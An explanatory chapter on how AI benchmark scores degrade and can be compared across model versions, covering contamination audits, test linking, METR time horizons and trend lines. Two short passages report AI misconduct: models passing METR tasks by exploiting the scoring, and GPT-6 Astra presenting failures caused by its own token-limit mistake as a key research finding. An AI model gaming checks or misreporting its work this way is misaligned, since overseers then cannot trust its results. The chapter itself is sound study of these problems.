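A fixed test becomes less useful over time. Its questions turn up in the training data of later versions (contamination), or the versions improve until nearly all score close to the maximum. Developers can also tune a model towards a test without training on its questions, for example by training it on thousands of similar ones. The examiner then needs a new test and a way to relate its scores to those from the old test.

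### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after experts had reviewed 1,699 programming tasks from an older benchmark and kept 500. Developers routinely reported scores on it when they launched models. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its own scores and urged other developers to do the same. The best score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test.

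Besides the faulty tasks described earlier, the other reason was contamination. Each task comes from a real bug fix in a public code repository, and many AI developers train on those repositories. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them had hidden tests that required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django, the software being repaired, had added such a parameter in about version 4.1. That information is in Django's release notes, so deleting every copy of the benchmark from the training data wouldn't have removed it.

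OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three other models about every task. GPT-5 was given the solution and had up to 15 turns to get GPT-5.2 Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview to reveal details they could only have learned in training. A second model rated what they revealed, and a further check made sure that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away in the strongest cases. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks, and Gemini did so for one task when given only its ID number.

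Thirty-one tasks are 6.2% of the test, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score. This doesn't prove that exposure caused the rise, because some of the 31 may have been lucky guesses at what the tests required, and a model that remembered a task might have solved it anyway. OpenAI says that exposed models are more likely to succeed but gives no figure for the effect. It also questioned only one model from each family, so the audit doesn't show whether exposure increased from one GPT version to the next.

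Other evaluators still use the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the group runs the 484 tasks it has validated on its own systems, and it significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026. Two scores under the same benchmark name can therefore come from different tasks and test conditions.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. When it questioned models about that test, it found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model reproduced a complete fix. But OpenAI's reviewers later judged about a third of the test's public tasks broken. A replacement needs the same checks as the test it replaces, preferably before anyone starts a series of measurements with it.

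### Comparing gains on old and new items

To find out how much of a rise in score comes from exposure to the test, the examiner can write new items that match the old ones in subject, format and difficulty, and give both sets to both versions of the model.

| | Old public items | New matched items |
|---|---|---|
| Older version | 70% | 68% |
| Newer version | 82% | 73% |
| Gain | 12 points | 5 points |

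The newer version scores 5 points higher than the older one on the new items, which neither version can have seen. On the old items it scores 12 points higher, and the extra 7 points are what one would expect if it had trained on some of them. The newer version also scores 9 points lower on the new items than on the old ones, but this is weaker evidence of such training because the new items might be harder. Comparing the gains on the two sets largely removes that problem, provided that scores on neither set are close to 0% or 100%.

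This check needs many items because the difference between the two gains includes the error in both. Suppose each set has 200 items and 20% of results change between versions. The 7-point excess then has a standard error of about 4.4 points and a 95% interval from −2 to 16, so it could be chance. With 400 items in each set, the standard error falls to 3.1 points and the excess is significant.

Even a large check detects exposure to the old items only if it differs between the versions. If both versions had trained on those items, both old scores would be too high, and the gains on the old and matched items might still agree. The check also misses tuning towards a type of question, because that tuning raises scores on the matched items as much as on the old ones. A third set that covers the same knowledge in another format, such as written answers instead of multiple choice, would give some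 idea of how much of the gain carries over.

### Private, recent and rewritten items

Private items are the best protection against copying from the web, as long as the vendor doesn't keep the requests it receives. METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks, has many private tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it therefore requires zero data retention from any provider it uses to run open models. Private items can't prevent a vendor from tuning its models towards the general kind of task once it knows what that is. For a test that has to be public, OpenAI recommends putting the files behind a password and relying on canary strings, unique markers that let developers filter the files out of their training data.

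Items written after a model's training data ends, such as this year's examination paper, can't have been in that data. But the examiner has to trust the vendor's stated cut-off date, and later fine-tuning may have used newer material. Examination boards also reuse ideas, so a new question may closely resemble an old one. A model with web search can look up the answer during the test. The next version may have trained on these items, so every release needs a fresh batch, which the previous version also has to take.

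Rewriting the old questions takes less work than writing new ones. Newton, Summers and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can ChatGPT-4o Really Pass Medical Science Exams?* with a 100-question sample paper for the British medical licensing examination. They rewrote each question three times, changing the patient, the wording and the answer options but not the point being tested, and doctors or a subject expert checked the new versions. In May 2024 GPT-4o answered 93 of the original questions correctly (94 according to the article's text) and 93, 91 and 95 in the three rewritten sets.

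So there is no sign that GPT-4o relied on remembering the wording. It answered all four forms correctly for 85 questions and incorrectly for one. Based on those counts, the margin of error for the difference between the original and rewritten scores is between 3 and 7 points, so a small inflation of the original score could have gone undetected.

The team also rewrote 27 questions from an American sample paper. GPT-4o got 20 of the originals right, then 23, 19 and 23 of the rewrites. The higher scores are probably regression to the mean, since the team had deliberately included five picture questions that GPT-4o had failed. GPT-4o also got 60 of 62 entirely new questions right.

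Newton and colleagues wrote 14 pairs of questions on the same material. In each pair, one question listed the possible answers as text and the other marked them as letters on a picture. GPT-4o got 13 of the text questions right and 2 of the picture questions. If an examiner had rewritten text questions as labelled pictures to check for contamination, the effect of the new format would have looked like proof of it.

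The study can't show whether a gain between versions was real, because GPT-4 took only a five-question pilot and none of the rewritten examination papers. Rewriting a question also can't rule out that the model has already seen its substance. A model that learned which drug to prescribe from a discussion of the original question will get the rewritten one right too. This made no difference to Newton and colleagues, who wanted to know whether students could cheat with ChatGPT, but it matters more to someone who wants to know whether the next version can handle a case that nobody has written about.

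### Scores near the maximum

A test can also become useless without leaking. As scores approach the maximum, they become less useful for telling which version is better (the ceiling effect). If one version answers 97 of 100 questions correctly, the next can answer at most three more, however much it has improved.

Faulty items lower the ceiling further. If 6 of the 100 answers in the key are wrong, a model that knows every correct answer will score 94. If the next version scores 97, it has matched at least three of the key's wrong answers, by luck, through a shared misconception or because it was exposed to the key. A rise above 94 is therefore a reason for suspicion. A better version may even lose points if its predecessor shared the key's mistakes.

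SWE-bench Verified seems to have been close to this point. If a model without inside knowledge couldn't pass any of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's engineers found faulty, its highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. An examiner with a high-scoring version should read the items it still gets wrong. If most of them are faulty, the test can measure little further improvement.

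A test can go from too hard to too easy very quickly. According to ARC Prize, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, the puzzle test that preceded ARC-AGI-3, in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. Someone running that test once a year could have had only one useful result between a score near zero and a score near the maximum.

### Linking the old test to the new one

Linking means placing scores from two different tests on one scale. It requires something that the tests have in common, either shared items or models that took both. The usual method is the item response theory mentioned earlier, which gives the chance that a model answers an item correctly as

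*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *β*))).

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *β* is the item's difficulty on the same scale, and *a* is the item's discrimination, as before. If ability and difficulty are equal, *P* is 50%. The simplest form, the Rasch model, sets *a* to 1 for every item. Ability minus difficulty is then the log odds of a correct answer, ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)).

In this worked example, all the items within each test are equally difficult, and the old test's difficulty is set at 0. Versions 1 and 2 take both tests.

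| | Old test | Log odds | New test | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 80% | 1.39 | 30% | −0.85 |
| Version 2 | 92% | 2.44 | 55% | 0.20 |

The new test is about 2.24 units harder than the old one, whichever version's results are used. Version 3 takes only the new test and scores 75%, which is a log odds of 1.10. Its ability on the common scale is therefore 2.24 + 1.10, or 3.34, so it would have scored about 96.6% on the old test. On that test, progress would have seemed to slow from a gain of 12 points to one of less than 5. The gains on the common scale are 1.05 and 0.90, so most of that slowdown would have been a ceiling effect.

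In practice a program estimates each item's difficulty separately, but the assumptions are the same. The formula gives each version a single ability, so it can't represent a version that improves at law and gets worse at physics. Each item has to be equally difficult for any two versions with the same ability, and the harness and settings have to stay the same.

The versions used for the link also need scores well away from both ends of the scale. A rise from 98% to 99% is as large in log odds as one from 50% to 67%, so on a 100-question test, one lucky answer near the top can move the link by 0.7 log-odds units. An examiner should start the new test before scores on the old one get close to the maximum, which may not leave much time. If ability rose steadily between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the best scores on ARC-AGI-2 were between 20% and 80% for only about seven and a half months.

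### When the link itself has leaked

Suppose that version 2 had seen some of the old items and scored 96% on the old test, when it would have scored 92% without seeing them. Its log odds on the old test become 3.18. Based on version 2's scores, the new test is now 2.98 units harder than the old one, while the difference based on version 1's scores is still 2.23. An examiner who averages the two differences will use 2.61.

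| | Ability, honest scores | Ability, leaked old test |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Version 2 | 2.44 | 3.18 |
| Version 3 | 3.34 | 3.70 |
| Gain from 1 to 2 | 1.05 | 1.79 |
| Gain from 2 to 3 | 0.90 | 0.53 |

The leak makes the ability estimate for version 3 too high by 0.37, even though version 3 never took the old test. The estimate for every later version measured on the new test is too high by the same amount. The leak also makes progress seem to slow abruptly after version 2. The examiner can spot the problem by repeating the earlier comparison of gains in log odds, because the scores of versions 1 and 2 give different estimates of how much harder the new test is. The examiner can then correct the error by leaving out version 2's score on the old test and linking the two tests through version 1 alone.

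A link through shared items has the same weakness and may make it harder to detect. Suppose a new test reuses 20 old questions and only the newer version takes it. If exposure lifts that version's score on those questions from 60% to 75%, its estimated ability will be 0.69 units too high. The fresh questions will then seem 0.69 units harder than they are, and every later version's ability will be overestimated by the same amount. Without the older version's results on the fresh questions, nothing in the data would look wrong. Running both versions on every question is worth the expense because it allows that comparison.

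### How Epoch AI joins benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply nearly the same formula to whole benchmarks. The method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI keeps up to date. A model's predicted score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope *α* depends on how widely the difficulty of its tasks varies. A benchmark with tasks of very mixed difficulty has a low slope, so scores on it climb slowly.

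The team collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. No model had taken every benchmark, so the models that had taken several link the benchmarks to one another. The team dropped any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer, then used a program to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced all the scores at once. The formula depends only on differences between *C* and *D*, and doubling those differences while halving every slope leaves the predicted scores unchanged, so the team had to choose the scale's zero point and unit. They gave WinoGrande, an old and now easy language test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index uses a more convenient scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026).

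The same difference in capability can produce a small or large gain in score, depending on the test. On the original scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 at high effort 2.65. From those values, the formula predicts 83% for GPT-4 on WinoGrande and 93% for GPT-5, a gain of 10 points. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and a slope of 3, it predicts 4% for GPT-4 and 50% for GPT-5, a gain of 46 points.

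Someone following one family can use the index to compare versions that never took the same test. But many of the scores come from outside sources that used different harnesses, and the formula has no term for contamination, so models that trained on a leaked benchmark get a higher *C*.

Ho and colleagues discuss several other weaknesses:

- The method uses average scores, not results on individual questions. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, though the underlying answers would be the same.
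- The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is probably overestimated, because most models still score close to zero on them.
- One number hides specialisation. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

*Messier* (2026) fits the Rasch model to results on individual tasks and ranks 74 models in much the same order as Epoch's index. It compares only the rankings, so it doesn't confirm the size of the gaps between versions.

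### METR's successive task sets

Epoch's index has no real-world unit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes this as a trade-off, because the index can combine many benchmarks but its scores are harder to interpret. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete it, then fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

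If difficulty is measured by how long tasks take humans, two task sets share a scale even if they have no tasks in common. This works only if tasks that take humans the same time are equally hard for a model in both sets, and METR's first renewal of its task set suggests that this isn't quite true.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) replaced a set of 170 tasks with one of 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which left 102 unchanged. Most removals and revisions dealt with confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or tasks that a model could pass by exploiting the scoring. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models.

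| Model | Horizon, old set (minutes) | Horizon, new set (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 snapshot | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 snapshot | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

GPT-5's horizon was 26 times as long as the first GPT-4 snapshot's on the old set and 61 times as long on the new one. The later GPT-4 snapshot's apparent 57% gain over the first almost vanished on the new set. Nearly all the new estimates lie inside the old confidence intervals, but those intervals were very wide (68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5). METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. With the new set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two estimates use slightly different sets of models.

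When METR changed its task set, it also switched harnesses, replacing its own Vivaria with Inspect, which comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. It ran three models on both task sets in both harnesses, which lets readers separate the effect of the new tasks from the effect of the new harness.

| Horizon in minutes | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
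|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The new tasks lengthened o3's horizon in either harness, and on those tasks the harness made little difference. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 both did significantly better in Vivaria. METR concludes that the harness explains only a small part of the revisions. That seems right for o3, but for GPT-4o the harness mattered about as much as the tasks.

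Nineteen of the 33 models with old estimates never got new ones. Some were no longer available, others would have needed a heavily modified harness, and others had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. METR used the old harness to run GPT-4's March 2023 snapshot and o1-preview on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew them. For GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 it carried over the old estimates, so its long trend line joins results from two task sets.

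The larger set soon became too easy. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, so very few tasks remained that could show its limit. By 8 May 2026, just over three months after releasing the set, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. The scale is also least certain for the longest tasks, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest and relied on estimates for the rest.

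METR updated the tasks again in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the additions include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new AI tests for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Tasks like this raise the test's ceiling, but they may measure a different ability from the older, automatically scored tasks. If the next version improves at programming but still can't design a useful test, a single time horizon would hide the difference, so the open-ended tasks are better kept as a separate series.

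## What the trend line shows about progress

Once a series has three or four comparable scores, people will draw a line through them to estimate a rate of progress. The estimate depends on the unit on the vertical axis, the dates on the horizontal axis and the versions chosen as points. Even a well-drawn line describes only performance on the test, and only other evidence can show whether the models' work outside the test has improved at the same rate.

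### The radiology scores in other units

Takeshita and colleagues reported scores on the Japanese radiology examination of 40.3% for GPT-3.5, 67.8% for GPT-4 and 76.5% for GPT-5. In percentage points, GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 was about a third of GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5, but points are harder to gain near the top of the scale. Log odds, ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)), allow for this. The three scores in log odds are −0.39, 0.74 and 1.18.

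The time available for progress between releases also varied widely. OpenAI launched ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 on 30 November 2022, then released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and GPT-5 on 7 August 2025.

| | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in percentage points | 27.5 | 8.7 | 3.2 |
| Gain in log odds | 1.14 | 0.44 | 2.6 |
| Months between releases | 3.4 | 28.8 | |
| Points per month | 8.1 | 0.30 | 27 |
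| Log odds per month | 0.33 | 0.015 | 22 |

The slowdown looks slightly milder in log odds, but dividing the change by time makes progress seem to have almost stopped. Much of that impression depends on the start date used for GPT-3.5. OpenAI had offered models it later labelled GPT-3.5 since March 2022. If we measure from that month, the first interval is 12 months and the rate falls by a factor of six instead of 22.

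The later rate is also imprecise. If the earlier reconstruction of the question-by-question results is right, the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 has a 95% interval from about 1 to 17 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from close to zero to almost twice the estimate.

Using log odds doesn't settle which unit is right. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that measuring the pace of AI progress requires a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. Lewis thinks no such scale exists for AI capability, because every measure tracks something related to capability but different from it. On that view, the examiner can still say that GPT-5 did better than GPT-4 on this examination, since any sensible unit keeps the order, but statements about big leaps, small steps and slowdowns depend on the unit.

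### Why three or four releases can't establish acceleration

A curved trend line has a starting level, a speed and a change in speed. Such a curve fits any three releases exactly, so three releases can't show how far scores normally scatter around it. Four releases leave only one spare result for estimating the scatter, so the estimated change in speed would have to be 12.7 times its standard error to be significant at the 5% level. With six releases the threshold drops to 3.2, and with ten to 2.4.

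Adding questions to the test makes each score more precise, but the releases would still differ because one is a larger model, another is a cheaper one and a third had a new kind of training.

The estimated rate of progress across the four OpenAI releases in the business benchmark depends partly on which date is used for GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI released it as a preview in November 2023 and made it generally available in April 2024, so its point on the trend line could go at either date. Among these releases, the mean score was 63.9% for GPT-4 Turbo, 80.7% for GPT-4.1 and 84.9% for GPT-5.

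| | GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4.1, from April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4.1, from November 2023 | GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points per month | 1.38 | 0.97 | 1.11 |
| Log odds per month | 0.071 | 0.050 | 0.078 |

Progress slowed with GPT-5 when measured in points from April 2024, but it sped up when measured in points from November 2023 or in log odds from either date. The fourth release, GPT-5.4, scored 87.2% about seven months after GPT-5, which is a slowdown in both units. Someone who reported an acceleration after GPT-5 would have had to withdraw the claim after GPT-5.4.

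A change of pace can be hard to detect even in series with many more models. Epoch AI checked whether progress changed pace when reasoning models arrived. It found a change on three measures but not on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models no external tools. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration there.

### Release dates and test dates

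A trend line should normally plot scores against release dates, because they show when each version became available. Test dates mostly depend on the examiner's schedule. Takeshita and colleagues tested both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in October 2023, so plotting the two models' scores by test date would show a 27.5-point rise within a single month.

Plotting scores by release date is accurate only if the model tested is the one released on that date. By October 2023 OpenAI may have updated what ChatGPT served under both names, and the chart would then show a later model's score at the launch date. Testing a dated snapshot avoids this problem. For a web app or an alias, it is more accurate to plot the test date and give the release date in a note. Vendors may also hold back a finished model, and the delay can make progress look slow before the release and fast afterwards.

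Leaving out versions can also change the shape of the line. The radiology study skipped the models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so its chart has a straight segment nearly 29 months long. The gain might have come steadily or almost entirely with GPT-4o.

### Which version comes next

When vendors rename or split their product lines, an examiner has to decide which model continues the series. Jozefiak (2026), in *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, says Anthropic's three tiers, from cheapest to most capable, changed from Haiku, Sonnet and Opus to Sonnet, Opus and Fable, so Opus was no longer the top tier.

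The successor to Claude Opus 4.8 could be Opus 5, which shares the Opus name, or Fable 5, which replaced Opus 4.8 as the best model on general sale. The choice can matter a great deal, as it does on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects to a standard that a paying client would accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Opus 4.8 managed 8.3% of projects and Fable 5 managed 15.8%. A series that follows the top model therefore shows the score nearly doubling, while one that follows the Opus name has no new point until Opus 5.

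The tiers also overlap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judges Fable 5.2 not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. The two might score almost the same on a test of ordinary questions.

An examiner can choose each successor model by its name, by its price, or by taking the vendor's best available model. A company with a fixed budget probably cares most about what it can get for the same price, while someone tracking what the vendor can do should follow the best model. The examiner should state the rule in the analysis plan, because picking successors after seeing the scores would let them choose the shape of the trend line.

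### One family's line and the frontier

The frontier is the best performance any vendor's model has reached by a given date. A single family's trend line looks different depending on whether the family is behind the frontier, catching up with it or setting it.

In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports Epoch Capabilities Index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was therefore 4 points above its predecessor but only 2 above its closest rival. It set a record in mathematics, with 170, but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167.

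A model family that is catching up can improve faster than the frontier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October that Gemini 4 Argon, with a score of 166, had brought Google closer to the frontier than at any time since February. Google had fallen further behind after February and then narrowed the gap, so its trend line must have been steeper than the frontier's in the most recent period. That steeper slope is little evidence of how fast the whole field was moving.

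Their report also puts Argon level with Fable 5.1, so Fable 5.1's score was now 166, up from 164 in Lee's comparison. The score most likely changed because Epoch estimates all the models' capabilities together and revises them as new results arrive. An examiner who copies one score from the index in September and the next in October may be plotting a revision as progress. It is safer to download every score on the trend line again each time.

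### Better training or more computation per answer

A newer version may score higher because its training was better or because it does more work before answering. A trend line with one score per version can't separate the two. Extra work can have a large effect. In ARC-AGI-3's standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the effort setting.

Testing both versions at both levels of computation helps, but it may not give a unique answer. Suppose these are the results:

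| | Short answers | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Older version | 60% | 62% |
| Newer version | 65% | 80% |

A chart of scores at default settings might show a rise from 60% for an older version that gives short answers to 80% for a newer one that reasons at length. Changing only the version adds 5 points with short answers and 18 with long reasoning. The second gain is larger because the newer version's training taught it to make use of longer reasoning. Training therefore accounts for a quarter of the 20-point rise or nearly all of it, depending on which setting is held fixed. The examiner should publish the scores of both versions at both settings and not try to divide the rise between training and reasoning length.

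How much of a gain came from longer answers matters for forecasting and budgets. If most of it did, each further gain of that kind makes every question more expensive to answer, and the next one may be too expensive to use.

### Percentage scores and METR's time horizon

Readers can't interpret a score of 68% without knowing what the questions were. METR's time horizon avoids this problem because it is measured in the time a skilled person takes to do a task, which has a meaning outside the test.

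The two measures can give opposite impressions of the same progress. On tasks that take people *t* hours, a model with a horizon of *H* hours has an expected score of

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s* × log₂(*H*/*t*))),

where *s* is how much the log odds rise each time the horizon doubles. Suppose *s* is 1, every task in a fixed test takes eight hours, and each version doubles the horizon of the last.

| Time horizon | Score on eight-hour tasks | Gain in points |
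|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4.7% | |
| 2 hours | 11.9% | 7.2 |
| 4 hours | 26.9% | 15.0 |
| 8 hours | 50.0% | 23.1 |
| 16 hours | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 32 hours | 88.1% | 15.0 |
| 64 hours | 95.3% | 7.2 |

Measured by the percentages, progress sped up and then slowed down, while the horizon doubled at every step. The horizon would curve upwards throughout if plotted in hours, and its logarithm would form a straight line. Calling the progress steady assumes that each doubling of task length is an equal amount of progress, which is also a convention.

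In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues estimate that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That increase works out to a doubling about every 4.2 months. The two estimates may differ somewhat because a fitted trend also uses the models in between, and because the two horizons come from different sets of tasks.

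The trend combines models from several vendors. METR has published horizons for GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok models, and for Chinese models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. That makes the trend better evidence about the frontier than a single family's line, but it doesn't show how fast one family, such as GPT, is improving. METR also skips some releases. In mid-2026 it had no published horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, and it warns that its figures are not a complete record of the most capable models. The trend also doesn't isolate the effect of better training, because METR picks a harness for each model and checks that the model had enough tokens.

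The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

The horizon also averages over uneven results. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon on METR's first task set, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user can't tell from the horizon alone which of these groups their task belongs to.

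Human completion times are another source of error. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and says that someone already familiar with the project would probably be faster. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data without treating those times as exactly known. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons moved much more:

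- Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened their confidence intervals by 14%.
- Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

An error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time, because it shifts the trend line but not its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks, the long tasks would look shorter than they are and progress would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler couldn't check for this kind of error without more data from METR. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, even a 2.3-fold error in the horizons moves the date when models reach a given level by only about four months.

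### Trust scores that don't carry over

Newer models mostly do better on capability tests. *The Moving Target*, the July 2026 audit of trust benchmarks, shows that trend lines can be much less orderly on tests of truthfulness, bias or safety. The audit covers three generations each of four open-weight model families: Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. Every model answered the same 200 questions from each of five benchmarks, with three different prompts.

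Between one generation and the next, scores changed by 8.0 points on average, ignoring direction. Under a simulation with no true change, the average would have been 2.2 points. Of the 40 changes, 19 were downward (47.5%). The published scores also allow an average for each generation across the five benchmarks:

| Line | First generation | Second generation | Third generation |
|---|---|---|---|
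| Yi | 47.7% | 54.9% | 62.2% |
| Qwen | 55.8% | 61.2% | 49.5% |
| Mistral | 58.9% | 58.0% | 61.3% |
| Gemma | 51.8% | 52.6% | 59.8% |

Three of the four lines ended higher than they started, and the average change, with declines counted as negative, was a gain of 2.3 points, so the audit doesn't show that models were becoming less trustworthy overall. It does show that a version's score on a single benchmark is a poor guide to the next version's score. Gemma's accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, rose from 31.7% to 65.0%, while its score on TruthfulQA fell from 44.8% to 29.7%.

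The audit reports that TruthfulQA scores fell by 3.1 points per generation on average. A drop of 26.6 points from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 accounts for all of this decline. Without it, scores rose by 0.3 points on average.

Some of the larger changes may come from the test conditions. The audit limited every answer to 64 tokens, yet one of its three prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. For that prompt, the audit took the last option letter as the answer. A model that had learned to give long explanations might run out of tokens before answering, leaving a letter it had mentioned only in passing. Part of Yi's steady rise isn't progress over time, because its second and third generations came out at about the same time and differ mainly in size (6 billion and 9 billion parameters).

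The audit states its limits. Four of the five benchmarks are non-standard variants, and two of those use labels derived by rule. The models were compressed and had at most 12 billion parameters. The audit didn't check for contamination, and it kept only totals, so nobody can do a paired comparison of the individual answers. It excludes closed models such as GPT and Claude from its conclusions. Its recommendations are modest and don't depend on the exact size of the changes. It recommends dating each trust score, attaching it to one version, and testing again after each substantial release.

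### Level on an index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch AI has tried to measure directly whether models can do its staff's jobs. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded six models on tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, using the standards they apply to employees. In the October round of 11 tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average.

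A score of 65% doesn't mean a model did 65% of the job. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compared the two newest versions, which were roughly level on Epoch's index. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, and none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. An index can therefore measure average benchmark performance accurately without showing a large difference that matters to an employer.

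Between the two rounds, Claude's score rose 17 points from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, while GPT's stayed at 65%, even though GPT-6.2 Astra had gained 7.6 points over GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness. This comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks or the grading may have changed between rounds. Epoch also removes tasks that models have mastered, such as basic chart-making, which keeps the test useful for finding what models can't do but hides progress over time.

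Fable 5.2's 17-point lead is also uncertain. If the gap between the two models typically varied by 20 points from task to task, the 95% interval with 11 tasks would run from about 4 to 30 points. The lead would probably be real, but it could be small or very large.

The two models rank in the opposite order on another test of work tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology, but call it bad at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect frontier models to be most valuable and left out others, including government and real estate. Real work varies as much as test questions do, so buyers learn most from tests with tasks similar to the work they need done.

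### Broad progress, or progress on checkable tasks

The strongest claims for trend lines now concern the speed of AI development itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to internal evidence. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the assessment estimates that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. With less confidence, it attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research.

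In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets the assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. People who take this view can also cite an index built from many benchmarks, METR's trend across vendors, and results on real freelance work. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent's success rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8%, though the software around the models improved as well as the models themselves.

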